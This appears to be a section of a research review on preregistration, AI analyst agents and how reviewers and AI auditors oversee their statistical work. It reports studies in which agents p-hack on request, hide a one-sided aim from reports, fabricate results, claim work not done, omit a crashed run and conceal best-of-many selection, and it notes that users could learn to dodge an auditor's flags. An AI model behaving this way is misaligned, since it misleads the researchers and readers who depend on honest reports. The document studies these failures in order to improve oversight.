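| Held-out data | Which data will test the final result | Everything the analyst does before that test |

Researchers preregister a study by recording a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the results. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the results exist, so publication doesn't depend on a striking finding.

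### The record among human researchers

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A 96% rate of positive results is hard to reach without selection. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true, studies would need a 96% chance of detecting each effect. If half the hypotheses were true, and studies had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, about 43% of results would be positive (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%), which is close to the figure for Registered Reports.

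The gap between the two figures doesn't measure p-hacking alone, though. Registered Reports restrict the analyst and also stop journals from rejecting null results, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. Researchers may also prefer the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, but only 44 of those registrations included a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses and how the researchers will test them. The main registry in economics requires little detail and makes the plan optional.

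Brodeur and colleagues tested for p-hacking and publication bias by looking for an excess of results just past the usual significance thresholds. They found no evidence that preregistration alone was associated with less of either, but trials with an analysis plan showed less of both around the 5% threshold. This is only a correlation from 44 articles, and people who write detailed plans may be more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues warn that it might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. They also found little p-hacking in randomised trials, so a plan might make more difference in observational research, where analysts have more choices.

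In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale when they used language models to classify about 100,000 political science articles. Among those that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in the abstract. Preregistered studies were somewhat more likely to report null or mixed findings, but the difference was small compared with the overall shortage of null results.

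One reason may be that researchers often leave out part of what they planned. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2016 study of a programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists and keeps the original questionnaires. About 40% of the published studies left out some experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some outcomes. Some omissions were probably harmless, since journals limit space, but a reader of the paper alone could not tell which. Teams in the immigration experiment did the opposite and submitted more models than they had planned.

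### One task, three sets of instructions

These comparisons can't show which part of a plan is responsible for its effect, because each paper had different authors. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had the same researchers do one task three times under increasingly tight constraints. The 146 teams estimated how much eligibility for DACA raised the chance of working full-time among people born in Mexico. DACA is an American programme that from 2012 gave temporary permission to work to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children.

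In the first task, the teams could choose almost everything. In the second, the organisers defined who counted as eligible and who belonged in the comparison group, and told the teams to compare how employment changed in the two groups. In the third, the organisers also gave the teams a cleaned dataset.

| | Free choice | Shared design | Shared design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
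| Width of the middle half of estimates | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Same, with precise estimates weighted more | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation of estimates | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Width of the middle half of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | 3 |
| Estimates that were statistically significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The shared design made the samples far more alike but did not bring the estimates closer together. The cleaned data did bring them closer, but only in the middle of the distribution. The standard deviation did not fall, because a few teams still reported absurd results. In the third task, one estimate implied that DACA had cut full-time work by 81 percentage points. Huntington-Klein and Portner found no statistically significant reduction in the variance of the estimates at any stage.

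The shared design seems to have failed because most teams did not implement it exactly. The organisers read the teams' code and found that only a minority had applied the full eligibility definition (20–25% according to the paper's text, or 47 of 145 by the counts in its table). Many mismatches were small, such as including people who had arrived at 16 when the cutoff was under 16. Four teams seem to have mixed up two codes and included non-veterans where the definition required veterans. The teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get the larger estimates that became typical in the third task.

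The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of constraints. Every team did the tasks in the same order, so practice may have helped in the later ones. The organisers also accidentally left an eligibility rule about education and military service out of the first set of instructions, so the first task covered somewhat different people from the second. The third task added cleaned data while keeping the shared design, so the experiment did not test the effect of cleaned data alone.

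Even so, the result counts against relying on plans written in words. The teams were professional researchers with precise instructions, and most still built the wrong group. When the organisers turned the same instructions into a dataset, the sample sizes became almost identical. For an AI analyst, the equivalent is to register the cleaning and analysis code, which leaves much less to interpret than a description of it.

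Teams in the third task still had to choose control variables and a statistical model, which probably explains much of the remaining spread. Across all three tasks, 435 submissions used 333 different sets of controls.

### Fixing the estimand or the specification for AI analysts

Experiments with AI analysts also suggest that fixing only part of an analysis in advance leaves a lot of room for conclusions to differ. Bertran and colleagues gave every agent the same estimand, but on the television data the agents still disagreed about the sign of the effect. They had chosen different controls, regression methods, standard errors and ways of pooling survey years. The researchers did not run the same agents without a fixed estimand, so we don't know how much wider the range of results would have been.

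When Miao and colleagues fixed the estimand for agents with opposing beliefs, similar gaps remained. Fixing it presumably prevents the agents from switching between stocks and flows of immigrants, so they must have made other choices that favored their beliefs.

A full specification constrains agents much more. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents one human team's documented analysis from the red-card experiment and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the details the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion.

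This was only one specification of a famous dataset, discussions of which may have been in the models' training data, and the agreement does not show that the team's analysis was right. But an overseer could easily test a plan in a similar way before registering it, by giving it to twenty agents along with fake data in the same format as the real data. If their estimates differ, the plan is too vague, and comparing their code will show where.

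### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models as measuring instruments, for example to label thousands of documents before a statistical test. Ordinary preregistration gives little protection here because a researcher can try many prompts in private and then register the one that worked.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the analysis before the model that will run it is released. The researcher develops the prompt and settings on current models, then registers them along with the statistical test and a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory analysis uses the first eligible model released after registration, so the researcher cannot tune the prompt to that model beforehand.

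The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the answer. One was to estimate how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the answer should be none, and the researchers counted a result of 3% or more as a successful hack. The other task used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. A dishonest researcher wants the model's output to show that people ate fewer calories on the second day, as if some treatment had worked. People actually ate fewer calories on the second day in about half the pairs, and the researchers counted a result of 53% or more as a hack.

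With 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, they found 23 hacks on the reviews and 44 on the diaries. On the next model released, 17 of the 23 and 32 of the 44 failed, about 73% in each case. They also preregistered their own experiment, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the last model before registration failed on the first model released after it. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

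The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A model that chose between the two days at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so many of these hacks may have been luck. The full results support this. Only 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and settings reached 53%, so a combination picked at random would miss the threshold 76% of the time. The hacked ones missed it on the next model 73% of the time, so success on one model barely helped predict success on the next. That is good for the protocol, but a fresh set of diaries might have exposed these hacks just as well.

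On the peer reviews, hacks that worked on the previous model also worked on the next one more often than chance would predict. Of the combinations that had worked before, 26% (6 of 23) reached the threshold again, compared with about 12% of all combinations. A better test would start with prompts that strongly and repeatedly bias a model.

Thomas and colleagues considered whether a researcher could wait for a better model without registering anything. Four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, so a researcher who waits without registering could still search for a combination that gives a preferred result.

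The protocol works because a new model produces new labels. It helps much less when an AI analyst runs regressions on an existing survey. If an agent has already found a specification that gives the answer its user wants, the next model will run the same code on the same data and get the same estimate.

Preregistration suits experiments on AI agents better, including the persona experiments, because each run produces new data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the main outcome and test, the decision rule, and how they will handle refusals or unreadable answers. They must also disclose their pilot testing, such as how many prompts they tried before settling on one.

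Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, a researcher could report that language models have a strong human-like anchoring bias, no bias, or a bias in the opposite direction. A researcher could even pick versions that showed the same bias in three different models and present it as a general finding. Disclosing the pilot tests would help readers judge such a claim only if the disclosure were honest.

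### A fixed evaluator and a final holdout

Some work can't start with a full plan because its purpose is to search for a better method. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a protocol that commits the researcher to the rules of the search instead.

The protocol uses four files. A written contract states the goal, the rules and the number of attempts allowed. An evaluator runs each attempt on the same data and returns one score. A script contains the method and is the only file the agent may edit. A log records every attempt, including failures. The agent changes the script, gets a score, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. When the search is over, the researcher scores the final script once on data that the agent never had.

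Shin tried this on forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The task was to combine the predictions of 23 forecasters into one, a well-known problem because a simple average is hard to beat. Three independent runs made 661 attempts in total, using data up to 2016. Shin then added data for 2017–2025 and scored each run's final method. The table gives the typical error relative to that of the simple average, so lower is better.

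| | Data used in the search | Later data | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best six or fewer forecasters | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Run 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Run 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Run 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

All three runs looked like clear improvements during the search. On the later data, Runs 1 and 2 still beat the simple average, but each lost about three fifths of its advantage, and Run 3 did worse than the average. Without the holdout, a reader would have had no reason to trust Run 1 over Run 3, which scored better in the search. None of the improvements on the later data is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 36 quarters.

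The log showed that the agents had drifted from their instructions. Shin had asked for a better way to tune one particular method and told the agents not to combine it with others. But the contract also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled, and the agents pursued them. Run 2, which did best on the later data, built a largely different method, while Run 3 stayed closest to the original request. An overseer who cared only about forecasts would be pleased with Run 2, but one who wanted to know whether the original method could work would have to read the log to learn that Run 2 had mostly stopped testing it.

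Shin also warns that a language model may have learned about the holdout period in training, even if the holdout data are not in the agent's files. The evaluator is a bigger limit for most social science because, unlike a forecast, an estimate of immigration's effect has no natural score. If the evaluator rewarded a closer statistical fit, the agent would improve the fit, but even a confounded model can fit very well.

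### Looking first and registering afterwards

The main objection to fixing the analysis in advance is that an agent can secretly analyse the data before it registers a plan. A user could download the immigration survey, have an agent run a thousand specifications in an afternoon, and register the most favourable one the next morning with a convincing rationale. The agent would then follow the plan exactly. The registration date proves only that the plan came before the paper, not before the first look at the data.

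Honest researchers have the same problem. Brodeur and colleagues registered a plan for their own study after collecting the test statistics but, they say, before analysing them. They can't prove that order, so they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory. AI makes the problem worse because secretly trying many analyses once took months of work and now costs a few dollars.

One response is for a custodian, such as a statistics agency, to keep the data sealed and give the analyst only a description of it. The analyst submits code, and the custodian runs it once. This prevents the analyst from seeing the data before choosing the analysis, but code written without seeing the data often fails or gets a unit wrong. When GPT-5.2 analysed the confidential futures data from a description, some runs produced impossible growth rates, probably because of similar mistakes.

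A practice file would reduce such errors. In the immigration survey, the custodian could keep each respondent's answers to the six welfare questions together and shuffle these sets of answers among all the respondents. The agent could then check units, missing values and strange codes, and debug its script, without learning how immigration relates to support. If the custodian shuffled the answers to only one question, the agent could still look at the relationship in the other five.

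Controlled access is a weaker version that suits data an analyst needs to explore. The agent works on the custodian's computer, which records when anyone first opened each file and what they ran. A reader can compare that record with the date of the plan. Custodians of tax and medical records often use such controls already to protect privacy. But neither approach can protect public data such as NHANES, because anyone can analyse a copy elsewhere. Sealing the data also doesn't remove published findings, such as the red-card results, from a model's memory.

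New data are the strongest reply because nobody can search data that do not exist yet. An agent could explore every NHANES release so far, register one analysis, and test it on the next. The drawback is the wait, since new language models arrive within weeks, but NHANES works in two-year cycles and the immigration survey covered at most five of the years from 1985 to 2016. New data, like a holdout, don't remove confounding.

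If waiting is impractical, a custodian can hold back part of an existing, unreleased dataset for the test. Holding back a random half makes the standard errors in each half about 41% larger than in the full data. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in the full data would have about a 51% chance in the held-back half.

For public data that an agent may already have searched, an overseer is probably better off treating the registered plan like any other reported analysis and checking where its estimate falls in a multiverse analysis. If that estimate is much more favourable than those from most of the defensible alternatives, the registration date gives little reassurance that the agent chose the plan before seeing the results.

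### The cost of a poor plan

A commitment also binds the analyst to any mistakes in the plan. In the DACA experiment, the first instructions left out an eligibility rule on education or military service, so 115 of 145 teams applied no such limit when they defined the eligible group. These teams agreed with one another, but their definition was wrong. Huntington-Klein and Portner warn that standards without evidence behind them could reduce disagreement "around wrong answers".

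Some bad choices become obvious only when the results come in. An analyst in the finance experiment who had registered a plan to average percentage changes, and then got an absurd growth rate, should change the method. Brodeur and colleagues list less dramatic reasons for departing from a plan, such as participants dropping out of a trial, few people taking up the treatment, or a better statistical method becoming available. A decision rule can also be too strict, as when Liu's agents became much worse at detecting real signals.

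Forbidding such changes would be foolish. The usual compromise is to let researchers depart from the plan if they disclose it, and Brodeur and colleagues want economics journals to encourage or require such disclosure. I would go further for AI analysts, since running an extra analysis takes them almost no effort.

 

Analysts should run the registered analysis even when it looks wrong, and report it next to the revised one with the reason for the change. Readers can then see how much the change mattered. If the change reverses the conclusion, the new conclusion needs a test on new data.

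Agents also make detailed plans easier to write. Brodeur and colleagues point out that writing a thorough plan takes a lot of time, which is hardest for researchers with few resources. An agent can draft one in minutes, with instructions for likely problems, such as what to do if a fifth of the participants drop out. But a long plan can still commit the analyst to very little. If it lists forty outcomes without specifying which one will determine the conclusion, the analyst can choose one after seeing the results.

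Sometimes nobody knows which specification is best, for example, whether to control for fatigue when studying inflammation and depression. The analyst can then register both versions and a rule for combining them, such as claiming an effect only if it appears in both. This keeps the conclusion from depending on a single guess and stops the analyst from choosing which version to believe after seeing the estimates.

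## Exposing the analytic choices to reviewers

A plan covers only the choices its author thought of, and for public data nobody can be sure that the plan was written before the analysis. An overseer can also let reviewers look at the choices the analyst actually made. How much they catch depends largely on what they can read, which ranges from a short summary to every line of code.

### A summary of the reported analysis

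Miao and colleagues showed their reviewers very little. For each of the 160 headline analyses by agents with opposing beliefs, an AI reviewer received the research question, a description of the dataset, and a summary of the outcome, sample, controls, model and standard errors. The reviewer had to fail any analysis with an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate. It passed 86%. Statisticians judged 40 of the analyses the same way, with three votes on each, and passed 31 by majority.

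Analyses that contradicted each other therefore mostly passed, but this doesn't mean the reviewers were careless. Each agent had picked its result from a hundred specifications, and even an expert reader can't work out the other 99 from a description of one. Before the review, another agent had also checked each script and repaired faulty standard errors and tests, so the original scripts might well have failed more often.

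The statisticians' agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose each expert passes three quarters of all analyses, which roughly fits the finding that a majority passed 31 of the 40. Two experts would then agree on about 74% of analyses, compared with 63% by chance. If one expert rejected an analysis, a second would reject it slightly less than half the time.

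So one expert's verdict, whether favorable or not, is weak evidence about an analysis. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about ten experts per analysis by the standard formula for combining raters, and journals usually ask two or three. Disagreement among experts also limits how much we can learn from comparing an AI reviewer with them, because they have no settled opinion for it to match.

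### The full transcript

Bertran and colleagues gave their AI auditor much more, namely the whole conversation behind each run, including the code and its intermediate output. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the role of a demanding journal reviewer, read this and then graded the report on about a dozen points, such as whether the analysis estimated the right quantity and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. In pilot runs, some agents had written confident reports about results they had made up. A reader can catch this by checking the transcript for the output behind each number.

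The auditor rejected about a third of the 4,946 runs. The table shows the percentage it rejected for each model and persona.

| Analyst's model | Sceptical | Neutral | Believes the hypothesis | Seeks support | Encouraged to p-hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
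| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

Unlike the other models, Haiku had its runs rejected only slightly more often when the instructions encouraged p-hacking (32%) than when they were neutral (29%). Haiku may not have acted on the encouragement, or it may have p-hacked in ways the auditor missed.

The auditor also ran on the same model as the Sonnet analysts, whose neutral runs it rejected least often. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite evidence that language models can recognise and prefer their own output, so a different model would have been a safer auditor.

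The rejections could not close the gap between the personas' verdicts because the auditor compares each run with a standard of good practice, and a specification found by searching can meet that standard. Suppose a tenth of all reports came from agents encouraged to p-hack and the rest from neutral ones. At the overall rates in the table, the p-hackers would still account for about 6% of accepted reports. A determined user could also try again. If each attempt has a 43% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts passes is 94%.

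The instructions for the milder confirmation-seeking persona told the agent to describe its one-sided aim in the report, while those for the stronger one added, "Do not mention this anywhere in your report." The auditor rejected 53% of the milder persona's runs and 57% of the stronger one's, so hiding the aim apparently gave the agents little protection from a reader with the transcript. However, a full transcript would normally include the agent's instructions. If the auditor saw them, it may have rejected some runs for what the user asked rather than what the agent did. Rerunning the auditor with the instructions removed would settle this.

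Software can catch some errors without a reviewer. In just under 1% of the analyses, the agent mixed up the direction of the effect, for example by reporting support for the hypothesis when its estimate pointed the other way. The auditor did not catch these errors consistently. Bertran and colleagues fixed them with a short program that compared the sign of each estimate with the prediction.

### Code next to the written report

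A single transcript in that experiment could run to 250 messages, and few people will read many of those. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) describe a tool that uses a language model to mark the lines of code that carry out each analytic decision, then looks for the passage in the written report that describes it. They tried it on 204 of Bertran's red-card analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on the scripts of 19 human teams from the original experiment. The tool found 3,946 decisions, about 18 per analysis.

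From the prose alone, the tool could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI reports and 53% of those in the human ones. When a report did mention a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for the AI analysts and 85% for the human teams. Only 7% to 9% of decisions were silent, meaning they appeared in the code but nowhere in the report. Silent decisions were measured separately from recovery, and they were probably much rarer than unrecovered ones because a report can mention a decision too vaguely for anyone to reconstruct it. For example, "we adjusted for player characteristics" doesn't specify which characteristics were used as controls.

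The agents' reports were fuller than the human ones, but the comparison favors the agents because their instructions required them to document every methodological choice. An agent given an ordinary request might document far fewer. The comparison also includes only nineteen human teams.

At 18 decisions per analysis, a rate of 7% to 9% means one or two silent decisions in each. The rate roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues had Claude Sonnet do the reading instead of Claude Opus. They have not established which model was more accurate, so three silent decisions per analysis would be just as consistent with the evidence. The count also doesn't measure importance. In this dataset, the choice of standard errors had the strongest link to the verdict, so one silent decision about standard errors could matter more than several about how to group playing positions.

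### Grouping choices without a preset list

To compare analyses, a reviewer needs to know which choices are alternatives. The usual method is to write a list of choices and sort each analysis into it. Bertran's list for the red-card data had 21 slots, and a third of the 1,120 choices extracted from the agents' work fitted none of the slots. ForkSCOPE has no preset list, and it found choices that few people would think to list, such as trying specifications outside the submitted script or switching off all the software's warnings.

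The tool builds its groups from the scripts in two steps. It first merges descriptions of actions that could be swapped without changing what the analysis did. In doubtful cases it keeps the descriptions separate, because a wrong merge would make analysts appear to agree when they did not.

It then sorts the actions into forks, which are sets of rival answers to one question. Two actions are rivals if a competent analyst couldn't do both in a single script. For example, the main model can't both include and leave out a player's position, so those actions are rivals. An analyst can drop players who have no skin-tone rating and also adjust the standard errors for repeated referees, so those actions belong to different forks. Robustness checks are exempt, since their purpose is to try the alternatives. If two supposed rivals appear together in at least two scripts, the tool puts them in separate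 forks.

This gave 317 forks, most of them reached by only a few analyses. That total is not very meaningful, because repeating the last step on identical input gave anywhere from about 281 to 317. The forks that many analyses reached were much more stable. In one build, 40 forks were each reached by more than ten analyses, and all 40 appeared again when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt everything from scratch.

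Seventeen forks were both common and contested. In runs left out of the fit, the agents' choices at these forks predicted about 26% of the variation in their verdicts but only 3% of the variation in their odds ratios. This resembles the earlier finding that conclusions can change while estimates stay about the same. However, some of the link between choices and verdicts may come from the mix of personas. An agent whose persona favors finding support may choose particular standard errors and also declare support more readily, which would link the two even if the standard errors made no difference.

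ForkSCOPE shows reviewers how much each fork in the analysis affects the result, but not the direction in which each option moves it. Balaji and colleagues want reviewers to judge each option on its merits, and showing the directions would help anyone trying to choose options that produce a preferred answer.

This is sensible for the first stage of a review, but it also hides any tendency to take the options that favour the analyst's beliefs, which is the pattern that exposed Miao's agents. Reviewers could instead first record which options they consider defensible, without seeing the directions, and then see which way the analyst's choices leaned. An analyst who made twelve two-way choices by independent coin tosses would take the favourable side every time with probability 1 in 4,096. Real choices are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but a reviewer who saw that pattern would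 still have good reason to ask questions.

### Papers checked against their own files

The red-card scripts are short, but *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether write-ups of longer projects match the work. Scientists in fields such as plasma physics and materials science proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers, and an AI judge compared every paper with its code and logs.

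Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. The judge found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and claims of work the agent had not done in 68. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who drew their misattributed numbers from these same papers, give typical examples. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

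The check was strict, since a paper failed if it missed any one of about 18 criteria. Claude Opus 5.5's papers met 90% of the criteria, but only 4 of the 15 passed. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough to pass, the number of passes across all agents would have risen from 21 to 31, and six of the nine agents would still have had no passes.

The result also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best-scoring agent, with 11 passes out of 15. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had but ranked the three groups of developers in the same order. Favouritism is so unlikely to explain the ranking, but 114 should not be taken as an exact count of dishonest papers. Even if passes doubled to 42, more than two thirds of the papers would fail.

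Selective reporting looks rare in these results, with failures on only 5% of the criteria that covered it. This is not very reassuring, because a judge can find selective reporting only if the agent kept a record of the runs it discarded, whereas it can find a mismatch by comparing two files. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, even though the agents had the requirements from the start. Depending on the task, these included a dated plan or a record of attempted work. An overseer who wants a complete log should have the surrounding software write it automatically.

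An agent's own checks can't replace showing reviewers its analytic choices. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that everything had run, but took the list of expected runs from the faulty schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, so a reviewer who trusted that output would not have known that four planned experiments were missing.

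### Good plans with the wrong code

A written plan can mislead a reviewer in much the same way. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease. The agent wrote and carried out its own plan in nine runs, followed a plan the investigators had written in another nine, and only proposed research questions in a further nine.

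The two best plans led to some of the worst code. Under one plan, the main model had to leave out the number of injections, but the code included it. This changed the hazard ratio for starting vision from the published 1.43 to 1.33. (A ratio of 1.43 means eyes that started with vision five letters better reached good vision at a 43% higher rate.) The script for the other plan crashed, and the agent reported results from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. Meanwhile, the run with the vaguest plan selected the right eyes.

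The investigators' plan also excluded the number of injections and explained why, but the agents still included it. Wu and colleagues conclude that a reviewer should check the formula in the code rather than rely on the plan. The nine plans show that a reviewer can approve an excellent plan and still receive an analysis that ignores it, though nine are too few to show that a good plan makes no difference.

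Some departures from the published study barely changed the result. Seven runs included 184 fewer eyes, in at least six cases because the code excluded borderline values. Five of the seven reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, or about 1.44 over five letters (1.075⁵), which is nearly the same as the published figure. The published analysis also had flaws. It ignored that two eyes can belong to one patient, and some of its variables violated an assumption of the model. The agents mostly copied these flaws without comment, although they ran nearly all the missing checks when asked.

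A clinical review of the 17 written summaries found eight satisfactory in every respect. In one of the two worst, an error in the code had reversed a result, and the agent reported that better starting vision was "paradoxically" associated with a shorter period of good vision.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

An agent that can present the result of a coding error as a medical paradox can presumably justify any analytic choice. Reviewers who read transcripts will see many such justifications and need to know how far to trust them.

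Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 as evidence that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive. Those papers tested models that are very old, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens today. But in Gunsilius's reruns, the choices of GPT-6 Luna, a current model, did not match its stated restraint.

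A stated reason can also be true but omit something important. Miao's pro-immigration agent gave a good objection to pooled estimates, but we can't tell from its transcript whether it would have objected to an estimate that supported its position.

An overseer can test whether an agent's objections depend on the result by changing the result and keeping everything else the same. The overseer would stop the agent just before it sees its first estimates, then continue from that point 40 times, showing a negative estimate in half the reruns and a positive one of the same size in the other half. Suppose the agent objects to the pooled model in 18 of the 20 reruns with the unwelcome result and in 4 of the 20 with the welcome one. The objection is equally valid in all 40, so its validity can't explain the difference. The overseer doesn't need to know what the agent was thinking to run this test.

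Transcripts are more trustworthy when they contain something unflattering to the agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' reports mentioned this selection in passing or not at all, but their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. An agent has little reason to write that it is picking the best of many runs unless it is doing so. A transcript that gives good statistical reasons for the agent's choices is much weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. That evidence may weaken further if users learn which phrases make an auditor reject a run and choose agents that avoid them.

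Reviewers often don't need to know whether the agent's stated reason for a choice was its real one. If controlling for position is the right choice, it remains right whatever led the agent to it. The real reason matters when several options are equally defensible, because then the reviewer wants to know whether the agent chose based on the results. Reruns and complete logs are much better evidence of that than the agent's explanations.

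### Publishing the prompts

Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should also publish the exact prompts, as they would code and data. Their strongest persona shows why this would help. A reader with only the report and final script would have seen a tidy analysis, with no sign that the user had demanded support for the hypothesis and told the agent not to mention the demand. The prompt shows both instructions and takes a few minutes to read.

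Publishing the prompt also lets readers test how much its wording affected the conclusion. They can run the same model on the same data 20 times with the published prompt and 20 times with a neutral one. If 15 of the first 20 analyses support the hypothesis but only 4 of the second 20 do, the wording had a large effect.

But a single prompt is often not enough. Many users steer an agent through follow-up messages, so a useful record includes the whole conversation, any standing instructions, and the exact model version. Readers can't repeat the comparison once the developer withdraws that version. As with logs, a user can publish only the most innocent-looking of several conversations, and users who expect reviewers to punish honest disclosure will keep embarrassing prompts private. So the record should come from the service that runs the agent.

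The evidence for the proposal is also indirect. Bertran and colleagues showed that prompts change conclusions, which is a good reason to want to see them, but they did not test whether readers who see the prompts judge reports better. An experiment could show reviewers the same reports with and without the prompts and measure how well they identify those where the user had asked for support.

### Where to spend human attention

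All this material is useful only if somebody reads it. AI makes it trivial to check whether an analysis can be reproduced, as Jessica Hullman points out, but human reviewers are no more patient than before. Wu and colleagues describe line-by-line checking of an agent's code as a "verification time-tax" that could use up much of the time the agent saved.

AI reviewers take less time and money by comparison. The agents in Lee's experiment took about 14 hours per paper, and the judging took about 28 minutes. ForkSCOPE cost $804 for 223 analyses, or $3.60 each. But a person still has to settle the doubtful groupings, and nobody has yet studied how well reviewers work with ForkSCOPE.

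Combining different kinds of checks can reduce the human workload further. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their rule-based checker with a language model on 129 numerical claims. Both accepted 52 of the claims, and human annotators could trace 51 of these to the right source. Accepting those 52 automatically would leave 77 for people to examine. The language model was less dependable alone, accepting 19 of the 53 claims in the full labelled set that had no proper support.

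Handing the whole job to AI looks unwise. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* that people with AI help were better than AI-led teams at assessing whether quantitative social science could be reproduced, but no better than people without AI. Newer models may change that result, but for now it suggests using AI to decide what people should look at and leaving the final judgement to them.

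The format of the record also affects how much people can check. Shin could see that the forecasting agents had drifted from their instructions because the log listed every attempt in order. A table with one row per specification, giving the choices, the estimate and whether the agent reported it, would let a reviewer see most of a search quickly. The reviewer could then read the transcript only for the rows that look odd.

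An overseer should also have people examine some reports that the AI auditor has passed, because reading only the flagged ones won't reveal what the auditor misses. Suppose a team receives 200 analyses a month, has time to check 20 closely, and chooses 10 of those at random from the reports that passed. If a tenth of the passed reports contain a serious problem, the team has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of these in the first month, and about a 96% chance over three months.
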